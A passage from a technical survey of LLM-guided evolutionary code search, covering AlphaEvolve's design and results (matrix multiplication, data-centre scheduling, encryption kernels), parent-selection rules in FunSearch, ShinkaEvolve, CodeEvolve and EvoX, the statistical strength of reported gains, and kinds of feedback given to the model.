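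Edits can fail in ways that rewrites cannot. If the model miscopies the passage it is replacing, the system finds no match. If it renames a variable in one place but not another, the program crashes. A rewrite suits short programs and changes of approach. Enlarging the small circle in program A takes one edit, but turning program B into a numerical optimiser means replacing nearly all of its code. Novikov and colleagues make edits the usual format and let users ask for full rewrites when the code is short or needs to be redone from scratch. They don't report a comparison of the two formats.

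### Mixing fast and strong models

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, supplied many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. Whether a strong model is worth its price depends on how often each model improves the program and on the cost of scoring each candidate. Suppose a call to the fast model costs 1 unit and improves the program one time in 200, while a call to the strong model costs 15 units and improves it one time in 20.

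| Budget of 3,000 units | Fast model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring is free | 3,000 candidates, 15 improvements | 200 candidates, 10 improvements |
| Scoring costs 5 units | 500 candidates, 2.5 improvements | 150 candidates, 7.5 improvements |

With these fixed rates, it is best to use only one model. A mixture helps only if the models propose different kinds of change, or if their rates shift during the run, for example because the fast model has already found the easy improvements.

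### Scoring in parallel and storing the result

The scorer runs the new program, usually in stages, so that weak candidates drop out early. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as how simple the code is, and the system can add that grade to the scores or use it to reject a program. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several scores often improved the result even on the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores have different structures, so showing them together gives the model more varied examples. For the circles, a second score could measure the largest empty gap.

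AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate, because it needs only thousands of model samples. With tests this long, the wait for each result matters. Let M be the number of machines, T the machine-hours one test takes, and k the number of machines that share a test. If splitting a test adds no overhead, each result arrives after T/k hours, and the system tests M/T candidates per hour regardless of k. With 1,000 machines and tests that take 100 machine-hours, that is ten candidates per hour.

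Splitting each test across many machines lets more improvements build on each other in a given time. AlphaEvolve's best-known matrix program took 15 successive changes. If each test ran on one machine, those changes would take at least 1,500 hours, about two months, and the model would have to write 1,000 candidates before the first score came back. If 100 machines shared each test, the same chain would take 15 hours. Many tests are easy to split, such as those that run a search program from many random starting points. AlphaEvolve also runs prompting, model calls and tests at the same time, so that slow tests don't hold up the rest.

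Promising programs then go back into the database with their scores and output, and are available as parents or inspiration in later rounds.

### Faster matrix multiplication

The white paper's best-known result came from this process. The ordinary method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49.

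A scheme with R multiplications works as follows. Each multiplication takes one weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix and one of the entries of the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the R products. Write uᵣᵢ, vᵣⱼ and wᵣₖ for the weights that multiplication r gives to entry i of the first matrix, entry j of the second and entry k of the answer. The scheme is correct if, for every i, j and k,

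Σᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ,

where Tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the product of entries i and j belongs in answer k, and 0 otherwise. The table of numbers T is called the matrix multiplication tensor, and finding the weights is called decomposing it. For 4 × 4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, and a scheme with 48 multiplications has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights to choose.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in the equations. The scorer ran each evolved version from many random starts on several matrix sizes. It recorded the smallest R that worked and the fraction of starts that reached it, so a program could score higher by reaching the same R more often. Before checking a scheme, the scorer rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number,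 which rules out schemes that are only approximately right.

The evolved program added random noise to the weights, penalised values far from integers or half-integers, and varied its settings in cycles. It found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, which also works for real numbers. AlphaTensor had found a scheme with 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not extend to larger matrices.

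The 48-multiplication scheme carries over to larger matrices because each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix can itself be a block of numbers. For matrices of side 1,024, which is 4⁵, the scheme takes 48⁵ ≈ 255 million multiplications, compared with 49⁵ ≈ 282 million for Strassen's algorithm.

Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known count in 38, beat it in 14 and fell short in two. For some sizes the researchers had to add their own ideas to the seed program, but the 4 × 4 result came from a simple seed.

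| Matrices multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6 × 6 by 6 × 6 | 153 | 156 |

Anyone can check these results by multiplying out the published schemes, so they do not depend on trust in Google.

### Where the matrix results stand now

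Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gave a version of the 4 × 4 scheme that needs no complex numbers. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) shows that a change of coordinates turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one whose weights are fractions with denominators of at most 8, but that no such change makes all the weights whole numbers. Another 48-multiplication scheme cannot be converted to avoid complex numbers this way. The number of multiplications has stayed at 48, including in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026), which reduces rounding error.

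The 48-multiplication scheme did not set a record for very large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations, where the exponent ω is 3 for the ordinary method. Applying a 4 × 4 scheme with R multiplications recursively gives an exponent of log₄ R, which is 2.807 for R = 49 and 2.792 for R = 48. Indirect methods had already given much lower exponents.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, set a record for the exponent, ω, in August 2026. They used an existing proof method in which any valid solution to a certain optimisation problem gives an upper limit on ω. They first rebuilt the optimiser by hand to run on graphics chips, which let them solve a version with nearly 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000. That alone lowered the limit by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve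 then rewrote the optimiser, which lowered the limit further, to 2.371177. The total gain was 0.000162, about 40% of it from AlphaEvolve's search.

Each test took about five hours, and each new program started from the best solution its parent had found. Part of AlphaEvolve's share may therefore come from longer running time rather than better code. Dupont and colleagues do not report how far the hand-built optimiser would have got with the same number of restarts. They checked the final solution in exact arithmetic, so the limit holds however they found it.

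They also predicted that larger gains would need new mathematical ideas, which came within two months. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Other researchers soon gave their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) wrote out an algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument and its version in the Lean proof checker. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outsiders then rebuilt the Lean proof and two separate checkers accepted it.

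The lower bound on the exponent does not determine how many multiplications a 4 × 4 scheme needs. OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for each size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which rounds up to 12 for n = 4. The exponent gives a stronger limit for schemes that carry over to larger matrices. A 4 × 4 scheme of this kind with 22 multiplications would have exponent log₄ 22 ≈ 2.23, below the proven minimum of 9/4. It therefore needs at least 23, which is still far below 48.

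### What the ablation tested

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by running an ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time. They used two tasks, finding matrix schemes and the kissing problem. On the kissing problem, the full system had raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593.

| Version | What changed | Matrix schemes | Kissing problem |
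|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every prompt contained the original seed program | yes | yes |
| No context | The prompt gave no background on the problem | yes | yes |
| No evolved prompts | The system did not evolve its instructions | yes | no |
| No full-file evolution | The model could change only the error measure | yes | no |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture | yes | no |

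They ran each version three times and averaged the results over several targets. Every removal made the results worse, and they call each part's contribution significant. They show the declines only as curves, without numerical values, on a combined score that can't be converted into numbers of multiplications or spheres. The experiment therefore supports the claim that each part helps but gives little evidence of how much.

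The "No evolution" comparison bears most directly on the value of evolution. It is best-of-N started from the seed, so the model neither builds on the best program so far nor sees other stored programs. Novikov and colleagues did not run refinement, which would have separated these two effects. The gain from evolution could therefore come entirely from building on the best program, with nothing added by a varied population.

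The "Small model only" setting has the same weakness. It shows that stronger models help, but showing that the mixture helps would require a run with only the strong model. The ablation study also doesn't compare edits with rewrites or vary the number of programs in the prompt.

The curves are also plotted against a share of the compute budget that isn't broken down into tokens and testing time, so equal shares don't necessarily mean equal token budgets. The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't compare the system with a conventional search that uses the same machine time to tune the seed program's settings.

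### Work on Google's own systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its data centres, its chips and the software that trains its models. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave a machine with spare processors but no memory, or the reverse, so that no further job fits. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the possible machines for each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule is

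score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c equals m, so the rule favours machines where the job would use similar fractions of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 16 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = 0.125 and m = 0.5 and scores −4.875, so the job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would leave 14 processors but only 8 gigabytes free.

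The scorer was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the researchers tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. Once in use, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, according to Novikov and colleagues. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that can't run it.

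AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that runs on an accelerator chip) used to train Google's Gemini models, by finding better ways to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit the chip's memory. The researchers used half of the collected matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half to test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 4% to 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve saved "several months" of engineering time according to the white paper, but "weeks" according to the public announcement.

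AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a widely used routine for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. The system tested each change on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every input. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Engineers accepted the change, but their usual design tools found the same simplification independently, so that result adds little.

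All these figures come from Google's own measurements of systems that outsiders can't inspect. Deployment across its data centres is still better evidence than a benchmark score, because Google would have lost money if the simulator had been wrong. There is no indication of how much a few good engineers with a chat model, or a simpler search with the same scorer, would have achieved.

### Encryption on TPUs

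The encryption project of Gorantala and colleagues also comes from Google, but it is easier to check because the main changes are public in Jaxite, an open-source library. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. It is 100 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation, so small savings in its basic operations matter.

The seeds were already well optimised code. AlphaEvolve ran for up to 24 hours on 100 TPU chips, and each candidate had to pass correctness tests before its speed counted. The biggest gain was in bootstrapping, an operation that an encrypted computation has to repeat constantly:

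- Loading shared data once for every eight steps of a loop, instead of at each step, cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds.
- Splitting one large array in two, so that the chip could load data while it computed, cut it to 6.3.
- Removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats cut it to about 3.5 in the table of individual changes.

In the end, the complete operation takes 4 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.5 times. In a second encryption scheme, two operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times faster, mostly because the evolved code arranged its data in shapes that suit the chip.

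An early scorer tested only some inputs to a three-bit lookup table, so the researchers had to extend it to all of them to keep programs from exploiting the gap. They also checked that any change to the encryption settings kept the required level of security. A person still reviews the best program before it enters the library. The speedups are evidence that the loop can improve expert code, but without a simpler search for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loop was necessary.

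### Uses elsewhere and general release

A May 2026 account by Novikov and colleagues lists uses well beyond Google's data centres:

- In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.
- For power grids, the task was to decide how much each plant should generate within the physical limits of the network. The share of cases in which a trained model found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%.
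- In quantum computing, it suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs.
- In Google's Spanner database, new rules for merging stored files cut the volume of extra writing by 20%.
- The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.
- The logistics company FM Logistic made its routes 10.4% more efficient and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage is a cut in distance, the routes involved came to about 144,000 kilometres a year, so this was a limited part of a large business.

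These are success stories that Google selected, a few with a supporting quotation from the customer. The account omits how many projects failed, how many runs each success took and what they cost. Some of the baselines may also have been easy to beat. A model that finds a workable plan only 14% of the time leaves much more room for improvement than Strassen's scheme did.

Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made it available to all of them on July 9, 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The service provides the mixture of models, the program database and the component that builds the prompts (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*). Customers supply the seed program,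 the goal and the scorer, and InfoQ (2026) describes building the scorer as real work.

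## Choosing what to keep: elites, islands and archives

Any loop with a population needs a rule for which candidates to keep and a rule for how often to use each one as a parent. These rules determine how the token budget is split between improving the best program and developing weaker programs whose descendants might surpass it.

### One small case

Suppose a population holds four programs. Three are near-copies of each other and score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The fourth uses a different idea and scores 0.70.

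The simplest rule keeps the k highest-scoring programs and picks a parent from them at random, so it uses no compute on modifying poor candidates. With k = 1, the loop always modifies its best program, which is called greedy search or hill climbing. With k = 3, near-copies of the best program can fill the population, so a different but lower-scoring idea never becomes a parent.

Score-weighted sampling keeps every candidate and picks candidate i with probability

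P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is its score and T, the temperature, sets how much a difference in score matters. This rule never shuts a candidate out for good. At T = 0.05 the four weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.82 : 0.67 : 0.018, so the loop picks the different idea 0.7% of the time. T has to suit the scale of the scores. At T = 0.05, circle layouts that score 2.634 and 2.635 are almost equally likely parents, although that gap is AlphaEvolve's whole improvement on the old record.

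Rank-weighted sampling avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. A common version gives the candidate ranked r a weight of 1/r, so the last of four has the same chance of being picked whether it scores 0.70 or 0.07.

MAP-Elites keeps only the best program in each cell of the feature grid. If the three near-copies share a cell, the ones scoring 0.89 and 0.88 are dropped. A loop that picks each filled cell equally often then works on the different idea half the time.

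| Parent rule | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 (different idea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 3, equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| exp(s/T), T = 0.05 | 39.9% | 32.7% | 26.7% | 0.7% |
| exp(s/T), T = 0.2 | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 11.4% |
| 1/rank | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| MAP-Elites, two cells | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

### FunSearch: groups and islands

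FunSearch also samples by score, but it first groups programs that behave alike. The scorer runs every program on several inputs, for example cap sets in several dimensions, and programs with exactly the same list of scores share a group. Romera-Paredes and colleagues choose a group by applying the exponential formula to each group's combined score, such as the average, and then pick one program from that group.

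Grouping stops copies from crowding out other ideas. Suppose 30 programs score 0.90 on every input and one other scores 0.70. At T = 0.05, sampling program by program gives the 0.70 program 0.06% of the draws, while sampling by group gives it 1.8%, however many copies there are. In the small case above, grouping changes nothing because scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 make three groups.

Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs. (The formula in the paper has a sign error and would favour longer ones, so anyone who reimplements it should check the direction.)

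With n programs stored, the temperature is T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N), where T₀ and N are settings. It falls steadily from T₀ towards zero, which shifts the search from trying many ideas to polishing the best ones, and jumps back to T₀ after every N programs. If T₀ = 0.2, a program like the one above with a different idea gets 11.4% of the draws at the start of a cycle, 4.7% halfway through and 0.7% three quarters of the way through.

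All of this happens separately on each of m islands, which start from the same seed program. For every prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random, draws two programs from it and stores the result on the same island. Every four hours it ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the worst half. It then restarts each emptied island from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

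Islands help when a population has settled on an idea that no small change can improve. If this happens on one island, the others keep searching, and a later reset clears the stuck island if it has fallen behind. However, with m islands, each gets only 1/m of the calls. FunSearch used about a million samples, so ten islands would have had 100,000 each. With 150 calls, ten islands would get 15 each, which is hardly enough to develop anything. Resets also make the islands less independent, since each reset fills half of them with copies from the other half.

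### MAP-Elites: one winner per cell

MAP-Elites needs a function that assigns each candidate to a cell. A new candidate enters the archive only if its cell is empty or it beats the program already there. *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval algorithms, uses a typical grid. Its two features are code length and how much the code's text differs from the rest of the population, each split into B bins. Each island has its own grid, and a new program must score strictly higher than the old one to replace it.

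Which programs survive depends on the features. In the small case, suppose the only feature is code length. If the different idea has the same length as the program with 0.90, the two compete for one cell and the different idea is discarded. If the three near-copies fall into three length bins and the different idea into a fourth, all four survive and the different idea gets a quarter of the draws. The same problem arises with the circle programs from round one. Program A, the 5 × 5 grid, and program B, the stacked rows, are both short, so binning by length would probably discard B for its lower score. Using the number of circles in the longest row as the feature would separate them, since A has five and B has six.

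The number of cells in a regular grid also grows quickly as features are added. Four features with ten bins each make 10,000 cells, more than most searches could fill. A variant called CVT-MAP-Elites fixes the number of cells in advance, spreads that many centre points over the feature space and assigns each candidate to the nearest one.

*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) argues that the code features in OpenEvolve's default grid may be a poor guide to which problems a program can solve. It instead keeps a roster that admits a program only if it solves test cases that no earlier member solves. Members are picked as parents in proportion to a power of the number of cases they added. With a power of 2, a program that adds six cases becomes a parent nine times as often as one that adds two. GEPA, which evolves prompts, uses a related rule based on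 Pareto frontiers. Such rules suit tasks with many test cases, but can't help with the 26-circle task, which has only one.

### ShinkaEvolve: parents, duplicates and models

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin built at the company Sakana AI, is designed to need hundreds of samples where earlier systems needed thousands. It uses islands and a fixed-size archive, and an island's best program never migrates. Its preferred parent rule gives program i the weight

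wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_med)) × 1/(1 + Nᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Fᵢ is the program's score, F_med is the median score on the island, λ sets how much score matters and Nᵢ is the number of times the program has already been a parent. The score factor is one half for a median program and never exceeds 1, so score alone can at most double a program's weight relative to a median one. The other factor lowers the weight of programs that have often been parents.

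With λ = 10 and no offspring yet, the different idea in the small case gets 8% of the draws. Once each of the near-copies has nine offspring, its share rises to 47%. If it then has nine offspring of its own and still scores 0.70, its share returns to 8%. So a neglected program is drawn more often for a while, and it keeps the larger share only if its descendants do well.

ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicates before scoring them. An embedding model converts the editable part of each new program into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. If the new program's similarity to any program on the island exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether it is meaningfully different. In the small case, this would probably have kept out the programs that scored 0.89 and 0.88, and top-3 selection would then include the different idea. The filter avoids scoring a duplicate, but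 the tokens used to write it are already spent. It could also block useful changes late in a circle search, when adjusting one constant can supply the last digits but leaves the program almost identical to its parent.

Choosing among language models is like a bandit problem, in which a player must find the best slot machine while still playing. ShinkaEvolve builds on a standard rule that favours the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus for options it has tried less often. A model's reward for a candidate that scores s is exp(max(s − b, 0)) − 1, where b is the higher of the parent's score and the seed's. A candidate that doesn't beat b therefore gets zero reward, and one gain of 1 gets as much reward before normalisation as about 16 gains of 0.1.

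The rule can adapt when the models' success rates change during a run, but its reward doesn't include the price of a call. In the earlier example with free scoring, a bandit with this reward would favour the strong model, although the fast one finds more improvements for the same money. Bhan and colleagues set their schedule for OpenEvolve by hand. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash for 60% of calls in the first 100 rounds and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the rest. After round 100 they replaced Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and from round 201 they gave Opus 60% of the calls. They found the cheaper models good enough for a first working program but not for the final gains.

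### CodeEvolve: islands and recombination

In *CODEEVOLVE* (2025), Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues describe an open-source system that usually runs five or ten islands arranged in a ring. Each island periodically sends copies of its best programs to its two neighbours, at a rate of about 10%. A program can migrate only once, and an island's top program does not migrate. In a ring of ten, an idea therefore takes at least five migrations to reach the opposite island, and only descendants of the original program can bring it there. This gives the islands time to develop separately.

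At first, CodeEvolve uses 80% of its steps to refine good programs. It picks a parent by the 1/rank rule and shows the model that program, the prompt that produced it and the program's three to five nearest ancestors. In the other 20%, the exploratory steps, it picks a parent and a stored prompt at random, and a second model rewrites the prompt before the first one uses it. If the best score hasn't improved for five rounds, CodeEvolve multiplies the share of exploratory steps by 1.05, up to a limit of 50%, which takes 19 increases to reach. It lowers the share again once progress resumes.

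Older evolutionary methods recombine two programs by cutting and splicing their code. This works poorly with edits, because an edit replaces a passage in a single parent, where a passage from another program rarely fits. CodeEvolve instead adds two or three other programs to the prompt as inspirations, and the model works their ideas into the parent. On the 32-circle version of the packing problem, runs with inspirations but no ancestors beat AlphaEvolve's score, while runs with ancestors but no inspirations did not.

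### Is a weak parent worth the tokens?

The argument for diversity is that a weak candidate can lead to a strong one. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from assigning AI models to graphics chips. Refining a rule that sends each model to the least busy chip soon stops producing improvements. Further progress requires treating the task as packing items into bins, and the first bin-packing program may well score below the refined rule. In the circle example, B was the weaker program in round one, but it led to the optimiser.

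The argument against diversity is that most weak candidates never lead to a new best program, yet take as much compute to change as good ones. Assumpção and colleagues measured how often a step improved on its parent in the 32-circle problem. Exploratory steps did so 42% of the time when the parent came from the weakest quarter of the programs and never when it came from the strongest quarter. Refining steps did so 74% of the time for the weakest quarter and 13% for the strongest. Weak programs are easier to improve, but improving them helps only if the chain of improvements eventually overtakes the best program.

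A rough calculation shows when developing a different idea is better than working on the best program. Let p be the chance that one call improves the best program, and suppose the different idea takes c calls to develop and has a probability q of overtaking the best. If the gains are of similar size, developing the different idea is better when q/c is greater than p. With q = 0.1 and c = 50, q/c is 1 in 500. Early in a run, when perhaps one call in 50 improves the best program, working on that program yields ten times as many expected improvements per call. After a stall, when only one call in 2,000 does, developing the different idea yields four times as many.

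The rule must also give the different idea those 50 calls. If the shares in the small case stayed constant for 1,000 calls, that idea would get about 7 under exp(s/T) with T = 0.05, 120 under 1/rank and 500 under the two-cell archive. Seven calls are too few, and 500 would waste nearly half the budget if the idea failed.

### Which differences exceed the noise

The same search can give very different results on different runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found their record cap set in only 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, three runs would all miss it 92% of the time, so if two versions of the search were compared using three runs each, usually neither would find it.

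The largest test of individual selection rules comes from *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026). Gupta, Lei and colleagues started from a greedy loop that always changes the best program, and added the parts of OpenEvolve step by step. They used four open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and three problems:

- the 26 circles;
- the Heilbronn triangle, which asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible;
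- an autocorrelation problem, which asks for a function that comes close to the limit of an inequality.

Each run had 1,600 calls with either of the two smallest models, 320 with the next and 160 with the largest. The greedy loop ran 30 or 100 times for each pairing of model and problem, and each of the other versions ran five times. The table gives each version's mean score, averaged over the four models, as a fraction of a benchmark.

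| Parent rule | 26 circles | Heilbronn triangle | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best program | 0.872 | 0.508 | 0.939 |
| Random among the top 10 | 0.877 | 0.530 | 0.939 |
| Best program 80%, any program 20% | 0.881 | 0.579 | 0.939 |
| Any program, at random | 0.817 | 0.425 | 0.930 |

Choosing parents entirely at random was clearly harmful, lowering the mean in 11 of the 12 pairings, which would happen by luck about 0.3% of the time. Choosing a random parent 20% of the time raised the mean in 8 of 12, including all four on the Heilbronn triangle, but a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in five. In the paper's own test across all 12 pairings, the 20% setting was the best of 30 set-ups, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this good by chance) of 0.023. Correcting for the number of set-ups tried raised the p-value to 0.68.

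The evidence for some of the gains they mark for single pairings is weaker than it looks. With the two larger models, their test returns a p-value near zero whenever the best of five new runs beats all 30 greedy runs. Even if the two versions were identical, one of the five new runs would be the best of all 35 by chance one time in seven.

The later additions, inspirations from a MAP-Elites grid and then several islands, did not reliably help and often lowered scores. The lower scores can't be attributed to the grid alone, because by then the loop had also switched from many changes per parent to one. These models are also far weaker than current ones. For a few hundred or a thousand calls, usually changing the best program and occasionally a random parent still seems a sensible default, because it takes two lines of code and no rule in this study reliably beat it.

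The developers of the elaborate systems report larger benefits from diversity, but with weaker evidence. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that their weighted rule beat hill climbing, which started well and then levelled off. Rejecting near-duplicates gave a large gain, and adding the language model as a second check gave little more. They call the gain from the bandit "significant" in the text but slight in the figure caption. They don't state in the main text how many runs the curves are based on, so it is unclear from these results which gains exceed the noise.

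ShinkaEvolve's record after 150 samples also seems to have come from an unusually good run. In a three-run test by Assumpção and colleagues with a 30-billion-parameter open model, it averaged 2.476 on the 26 circles. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 100 candidates per run, it averaged 2.464 with GPT-5 and 2.622 with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Developers of rival systems ran both tests and may have tuned ShinkaEvolve less carefully than their own systems. Even so, switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.0 Pro raised the average by about 6% of the record, roughly the gap in the table between the best rule for this problem and choosing parents entirely at random.

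CodeEvolve's ablations used three runs per version on the 32-circle packing problem. Ring migration was the only migration pattern that beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794. Connecting every island to every other was on average only slightly better than no migration. Among the archives, the CVT version of MAP-Elites had the best average. Assumpção and colleagues conclude that MAP-Elites is necessary to beat AlphaEvolve here, but the margin is too small to support this. Of three full runs of about 750 programs each, two beat AlphaEvolve's score by 0.055% and one fell short by 0.156%, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.122%. If the full version and an ablated one were equally good and two of their six runs beat AlphaEvolve, both of those runs would come from the full version one time in five.

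The advantage of the whole system is better supported. With the same model and budget, CodeEvolve's average beat the best of three runs from both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on five of nine problems. One of the five, an autocorrelation problem, is not a clear win, because CodeEvolve's lead over OpenEvolve's average was 2.2% and its own runs varied by 3.6%. The other four are clear wins, but they can't show which of the system's many parts produced the advantage.

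### Changing the strategy during a run

If polishing pays early and detours pay after a stall, a fixed rule will be wrong for part of every run. EvoX therefore evolves the selection rule along with the programs. A strategy in EvoX is a piece of code that picks the parent, the inspirations and the kind of change to request, which can be a small refinement, a structural redesign or anything the model likes. The search proceeds as follows:

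1. It runs the current strategy for a window of W candidates, 10% of the budget, and measures the rise Δ in the best score.
2. It rates the strategy as Δ × log(1 + s)/√W, where s is the best score at the start of the window. The same gain thus counts for about 1.6 times as much from a score of 0.9 as from 0.5.
3. If Δ is below a threshold, it asks GPT-5 for a new strategy. The prompt contains earlier strategies with their ratings, and a summary of the population, such as the spread of scores and how often the search has reused the same parents.
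4. It checks that the new strategy runs, and continues with the same population.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this on a task that asks for a program to filter noise out of a changing signal. A search that picked parents at random throughout raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stopped improving. EvoX began with the same rule and switched at round 20 to refining the best program, which didn't help either. At round 40 it began to combine programs that were good at different things, such as smoothness and fast response, and gained 0.119. Requests for structural changes to neglected programs added 0.056 after round 60, and small refinements added 0.022 after round 90. EvoX's final score was 34% higher than the random search's. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, since it did badly in nearly all of Gupta and colleagues' pairings.

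A window of ten candidates is a short trial. If a good strategy improves the best score once in 50 calls on average, it has an 82% chance of showing no gain in ten calls, and EvoX will then replace it. The damage is limited because EvoX keeps the population after each switch and keeps a record of old strategies.

With 100 candidates per run, EvoX had the best average in most comparisons with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. Liu and colleagues report the mean and best of three runs but not the spread, so a strict check is whether EvoX's average beats every rival's best run. It does in 8 of 28 pairings of task and model. One of the eight, a GPU-sharing task using GPT-5, depends on a single run that scored 30.52, while the other two runs averaged about 26.2, the same as the rivals. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result on 172 programming problems, where EvoX's mean score was 62.6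 out of 100, 24% above OpenEvolve's.

EvoX also differs from its rivals in the kinds of change it requests, so these leads don't isolate the effect of switching strategies. An ablation on the Heilbronn triangle comes closer. Liu and colleagues ran four fixed strategies, then ran EvoX starting from each. Of the fixed strategies, the two that concentrated on the top programs did best, and MAP-Elites lagged behind. EvoX kept improving after each fixed strategy had levelled off. This is one task with no stated number of runs, but the order of the fixed strategies fits the finding that greedy search is hard to beat on short budgets.

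Gupta and colleagues change strategy more simply, by starting several searches with different rules and stopping the weak ones. By the halfway point, the ranking of runs correlated above 0.7 with the final ranking in 11 of 12 model-problem pairings. Their best schedule starts 12 searches, keeps 5 after a quarter of a run, 2 after half and 1 after three quarters, which uses as much compute as (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5 full runs. In estimates made by resampling finished runs, its average best score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full greedy runs and 84.54% for five full runs with different rules. About 60% of the gain over the greedy loop comes from the smallest model on the Heilbronn triangle problem. On the same problem, the next smallest model did worse with the schedule than with the greedy loop.

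## Giving the model written criticism

A selection rule determines which candidates the model sees next. The designer of the loop must also choose what information to give the model about them, from a single number to a set of research papers.

### Five kinds of feedback

Suppose a program has to pack 26 circles, then 27, and so on up to 32. It works up to 30 but produces overlaps at 31 and 32. From least to most informative, the loop could return:

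1. A bare score. If the five valid layouts average 2.6 and the other two score zero, the model sees 1.86.
2. Per-case scores. The zeros at 31 and 32 show where the program fails.
3. Error messages and execution traces. A message might name the two circles that overlap and by how much. A trace records each step of the run, including every prompt and reply if the candidate itself calls a model.
4. A critic's written diagnosis, for example that the program adds circles to the last row without shrinking the others. Co-Scientist's reviews of hypotheses belong here, as do the recommendations that a separate model in ShinkaEvolve draws from earlier programs and adds to later prompts, as Lange and colleagues describe.
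5. Outside material, such as a published packing method that the model did not know.

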